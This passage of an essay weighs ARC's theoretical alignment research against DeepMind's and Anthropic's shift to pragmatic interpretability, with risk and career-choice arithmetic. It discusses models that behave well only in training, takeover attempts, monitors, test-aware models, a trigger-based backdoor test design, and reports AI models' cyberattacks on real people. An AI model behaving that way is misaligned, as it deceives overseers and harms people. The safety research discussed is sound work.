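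Checking results also takes time. A commenter on *Returning to ARC* posted a summary, written by the AI model Fable, of a private tool for analysing networks. According to the summary, the tool calculates the accuracy of AlgZoo's 432-parameter model from its weights, which would meet ARC's open challenge. The calculated accuracy, 0.953019, matches the sampled accuracy to six decimal places. This is suspicious, because a sampled average normally differs a little from the true value. The tool may have classified the errors in those same samples instead of deriving how often errors occur. To find out, someone at ARC would have to accept the commenter's offer of a half-hour look at the code, and AI makes it easy to produce many more offers like this.

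### What experiments can catch

The usual argument for adding experimenters is that they find mistakes before theorists build on them. Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire describes a possible example in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Early researchers found neurons that seemed to have several unrelated functions, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Much of the field attributed this to superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons uses the same ones to represent unrelated concepts. Researchers then built tools such as sparse autoencoders to separate those concepts.

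Cammarata went back to the early image model and now blames ordinary problems with its architecture. With later architectural improvements, and no change in size or training data, 99 to 100 per cent of the neurons in its last layer are easy to interpret. Cammarata presents this explanation as a working hypothesis. If it is right, an experiment that was possible years ago would have saved a lot of work. But the field had plenty of experimenters during those years, so hiring them does not guarantee that anyone will check the assumption that matters.

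ARC's riskiest assumption, its bet on tractability, will eventually need experiments. Christiano describes it as a hypothesis about how the work of explaining a behaviour scales compared with the work of finding that behaviour through training. Testing it would require explaining networks of many sizes and comparing the computing power used for each explanation with that used for training. ARC doesn't have this data yet because its researchers have analysed the AlgZoo models largely by hand. Once ARC has an automatic method, even a poor one, an experimenter could measure how it scales without much help from the theorists.

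Until then, ARC can get feedback in other ways. It found the loophole in its first matching sampling principle without running any experiments. Since it chose sampling as the standard to beat, its theorists have also used proofs and operation counts to tell whether an idea works.

### The turn to pragmatic interpretability

Google DeepMind's interpretability team relies on experiments much more heavily than ARC does. In December 2025 Neel Nanda and seven colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that they had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. They now try to solve problems that bear directly on whether advanced AI goes well, and measure progress on proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and hope will track a goal they can't yet measure. The team called on other researchers to join them.

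Researchers who follow their curiosity can spend too long on unproductive tangents, so *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recommends that they set a time limit and then validate their findings on a proxy task. It also recommends starting with the simplest methods, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing new ones only after those have failed. Nanda (2025), in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, gives an example from Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Simple steering, which changes a model's activations directly, worked better there than more complex methods.

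Anthropic's interpretability team has made a similar change. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that the team used to aim mainly to understand fully how models work, but now concentrates on research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Part of the reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who monitor only the text may miss more. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems this way. Anthropic also needs to investigate incidents, including cyberattacks by its models on real people and systems. It already runs production monitors based on tools that translate a model's internal activity into text, although Lindsey does not consider these tools reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

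Both teams have far more experience with large models than ARC does, and their retreat from seeking full understanding counts against ARC's bet on tractability. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda for the 80,000 Hours podcast, reports that interpretability has grown from a handful of researchers to hundreds in five years. Even so, Nanda sees no path to a deep and reliable understanding of what AIs are thinking. This evidence bears less directly on ARC's bet because most of those researchers wanted explanations that people could read, which ARC does not need.

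The advice to prefer simple methods that win on a proxy task would have been bad for ARC in 2024. Following it, the team would have adopted importance sampling, which misses well-hidden triggers. The first phase of ARC's contest also rewarded better sampling. Neither test included the kind of failure that ARC most wants to catch.

An experimenter could build a rare failure into a test by training a model to misbehave only when it reads ten particular tokens in a row. If inputs are ten tokens long and each token is equally likely to be any of 100, the experimenter can calculate without running the model that the trigger has a probability of 10⁻²⁰. The true probability of misbehaviour could be higher, because the model might also react to near misses. The worry about testing on today's models is therefore a reason to choose the test carefully, but it doesn't justify waiting for more dangerous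 models before testing anything.

### Christiano's reply

Christiano thinks the field is doing "a lot of great alignment research", but he sees a risk that most of it could stop working at about the same stage of AI development.

| Current research | How it could stop working |
|---|---|
| Shaping how models generalise from training to new situations | Capable models may learn to pursue whatever training rewards, however developers arrange the training |
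| Monitoring models and preventing takeover attempts | People may not recognise a malicious action even when another AI points it out |
| Detecting misalignment | Developers may find a problem and have no good way to fix it |

Ordinary training can only reward or penalise what a model does on the inputs it receives, so a model that behaves well everywhere gets the same score as one that behaves well only in training. ARC wants a training signal that also depends on how the model produces its behaviour, which could separate the two. Christiano believes such a method would probably work even if every competitive training process produced models that behave well only in training.

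In his view, if existing methods fail, current research will have given people months or years to find an alternative, but probably not decades. He expects those years to be chaotic, with immediate threats taking up most people's attention, and thinks it would be hard to begin an ambitious project then. ARC's work would give people a starting point.

One commenter objected that there are hardly any existing alignment techniques to break down. The commenter argued that most alignment work is reinforcement learning with hand-adjusted rewards, and that companies have had similar rates of security incidents despite investing very different amounts in alignment. If that is right, Christiano's estimate of the danger is too low and the field needs a backup even more. Christiano replied that he counts adjusting training environments as an existing technique and is more hopeful about it than the commenter.

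Christiano's reply justifies having some people work on ARC's approach, but it doesn't show that most researchers should. He says he underrated scientific understanding when he wrote a 2016 post, and he now thinks the large majority of alignment work should go into building it, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods. So an experimenter could accept his whole argument and still reasonably decide to work somewhere else.

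### One researcher's choice

Someone deciding where to work can start from Christiano's estimates. He thinks there is a 20 to 30 per cent chance that, before AI becomes broadly superhuman, developers will no longer be able to use existing methods to get competitive work out of an AI system without the system taking over. He gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals in time. Counting some smaller benefits, he thinks ARC's work over the next few years reduces the risk of takeover by "a couple percent", for example from 20 per cent to 19.6 per cent.

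That is a fall of 0.4 percentage points. As a share of the original risk it is 0.4/20, or 2 per cent. Leaving out the smaller benefits,

relative cut in risk = increase in the chance of success × share of the risk that success removes.

Christiano writes that doing the work now "significantly increases" the chance of success, and that success would cut the risk "by a lot", but he gives no number for either factor. Several combinations of values are possible, and the one in the first row below reproduces his figure.

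| Increase in the chance of success | Share of risk that success removes | Relative cut | Risk falls from 20% to |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 points | 50% | 2% | 19.6% |
| 10 points | 50% | 5% | 19% |
| 1 point | 50% | 0.5% | 19.9% |
| 4 points | 10% | 0.4% | 19.92% |

A 10-point increase would mean the goals are out of reach unless ARC works on them now. If future AI systems could do the same research quickly, the increase might be much smaller.

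How much of the risk ARC's success would remove depends on where the risk comes from. If existing methods have a 25 per cent chance of breaking down, and takeover follows in 40 per cent of those cases, that accounts for 10 of the 20 percentage points of risk. The other 10 would come from cases where existing methods could have worked but developers did not apply them well enough. If ARC's success helped only when existing methods break down, it could remove at most half of the risk.

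In the comments, Christiano conceded that current AI systems are not close to the limits of existing methods, and that developers could significantly reduce the chance of takeover by pushing those methods much harder. He called this "one of the main arguments against working on a project like ARC". He also thinks that technical people should, by default, work on reducing the risk in worlds where existing methods can scale.

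ARC's advantage is that so few people work on it. Suppose 1,000 people trying to apply existing methods better together remove 2 of those other 10 points, an average of 0.002 points each. If ARC grew to ten researchers and achieved Christiano's 0.4 points, the average would be 0.04 points each, or twenty times as much. This fits his claim that ARC is an exceptional opportunity.

But a new recruit may contribute much less than the average researcher. An experimenter who did a tenth as much good as the average ARC researcher would contribute 0.004 points. If the same person were three times as useful as the average researcher on existing methods, they would contribute 0.006 points there, so working elsewhere would be better. The comparison also relies on an estimate by ARC's own director, who admits to being biased about its agenda, and it leaves out possible harm. One commenter pointed out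 that compact explanations of how AIs solve problems could help developers build more efficient AIs, which by Soares's argument would use up serial time.

Christiano sees a significant probability that a failure would become clear within 6 to 12 months, so someone who joins might lose only a year of their career if the choice turns out badly.

### When a year is a long time

A year may be too long, given that Christiano estimates a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within that time. In the same November interview with Patel, he put the risk of an AI takeover over the next year closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent, and significantly higher if developers go at full speed without precautions that slow them down.

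If the chance of superintelligence stayed at one in three each year, ARC would have a 67 per cent chance of getting one full year, 44 per cent of getting two and 30 per cent of getting three. A result that needs three more years of serial work would then probably come too late. Christiano's 10 per cent estimate already allows for AI overtaking ARC's researchers, so it should not be multiplied by these figures. But he made it in the summer and might give a lower number now, since he told Patel in November that the prospect of very powerful AI had been on his mind "especially over the last few weeks".

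Some of ARC's plan already looks too slow for such a schedule. ARC would eventually have to specify what a model should be aligned to, and Winer wrote in a June ARC post that the team would be unable "for years" to test its methods for doing this. Even the chance to fail quickly is less reassuring than it was, because ARC might still find out too late that its approach doesn't work.

Short timelines make quick experiments more attractive, but mostly outside ARC. A better monitor at Anthropic could catch a real attack this month, whereas a test for an estimator is no help until theorists have built the estimator. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, quotes Christiano calling it the "obvious top priority" to find out whether AI that could overthrow the government is three, six or twelve months away. Finding that out is largely a job for people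 who measure and forecast what models can do.

A serial project could still be useful, because AI systems might do much of the serial work faster than people could. According to Patel, Christiano doesn't think any single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence, and the hope is that AIs will work out a solution as AI development accelerates. If ARC's ideas were already precise, AIs could do more with them, and people could check the results more easily.

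The other possibility is a slowdown. Christiano wants the leading companies to pause algorithmic progress until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft. Such a pause would benefit ARC more than most, because ARC would gain time without having to find or train anyone.

Other forecasters allow more time. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Patel reports that Ege Erdil gives about a 20 per cent chance of AIs more competent than any human expert before 2029, while Daniel Kokotajlo gives more than 50 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, told Tom Reed in June 2026 that superintelligence could arrive within two to three years. Irving also thinks companies' alignment plans might work, but he sees no compelling evidence that they will keep working through the transition from human-level to superhuman AI. That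 is a reason to want a backup, even if there is little time to build one.

The forecasts differ most in what they imply for training new people. Suppose an experimenter needs six months at ARC before their work is worth the time spent supervising them. If superintelligence arrives in a year, ARC gets six months of useful work. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, which would give ARC more than a decade of it.
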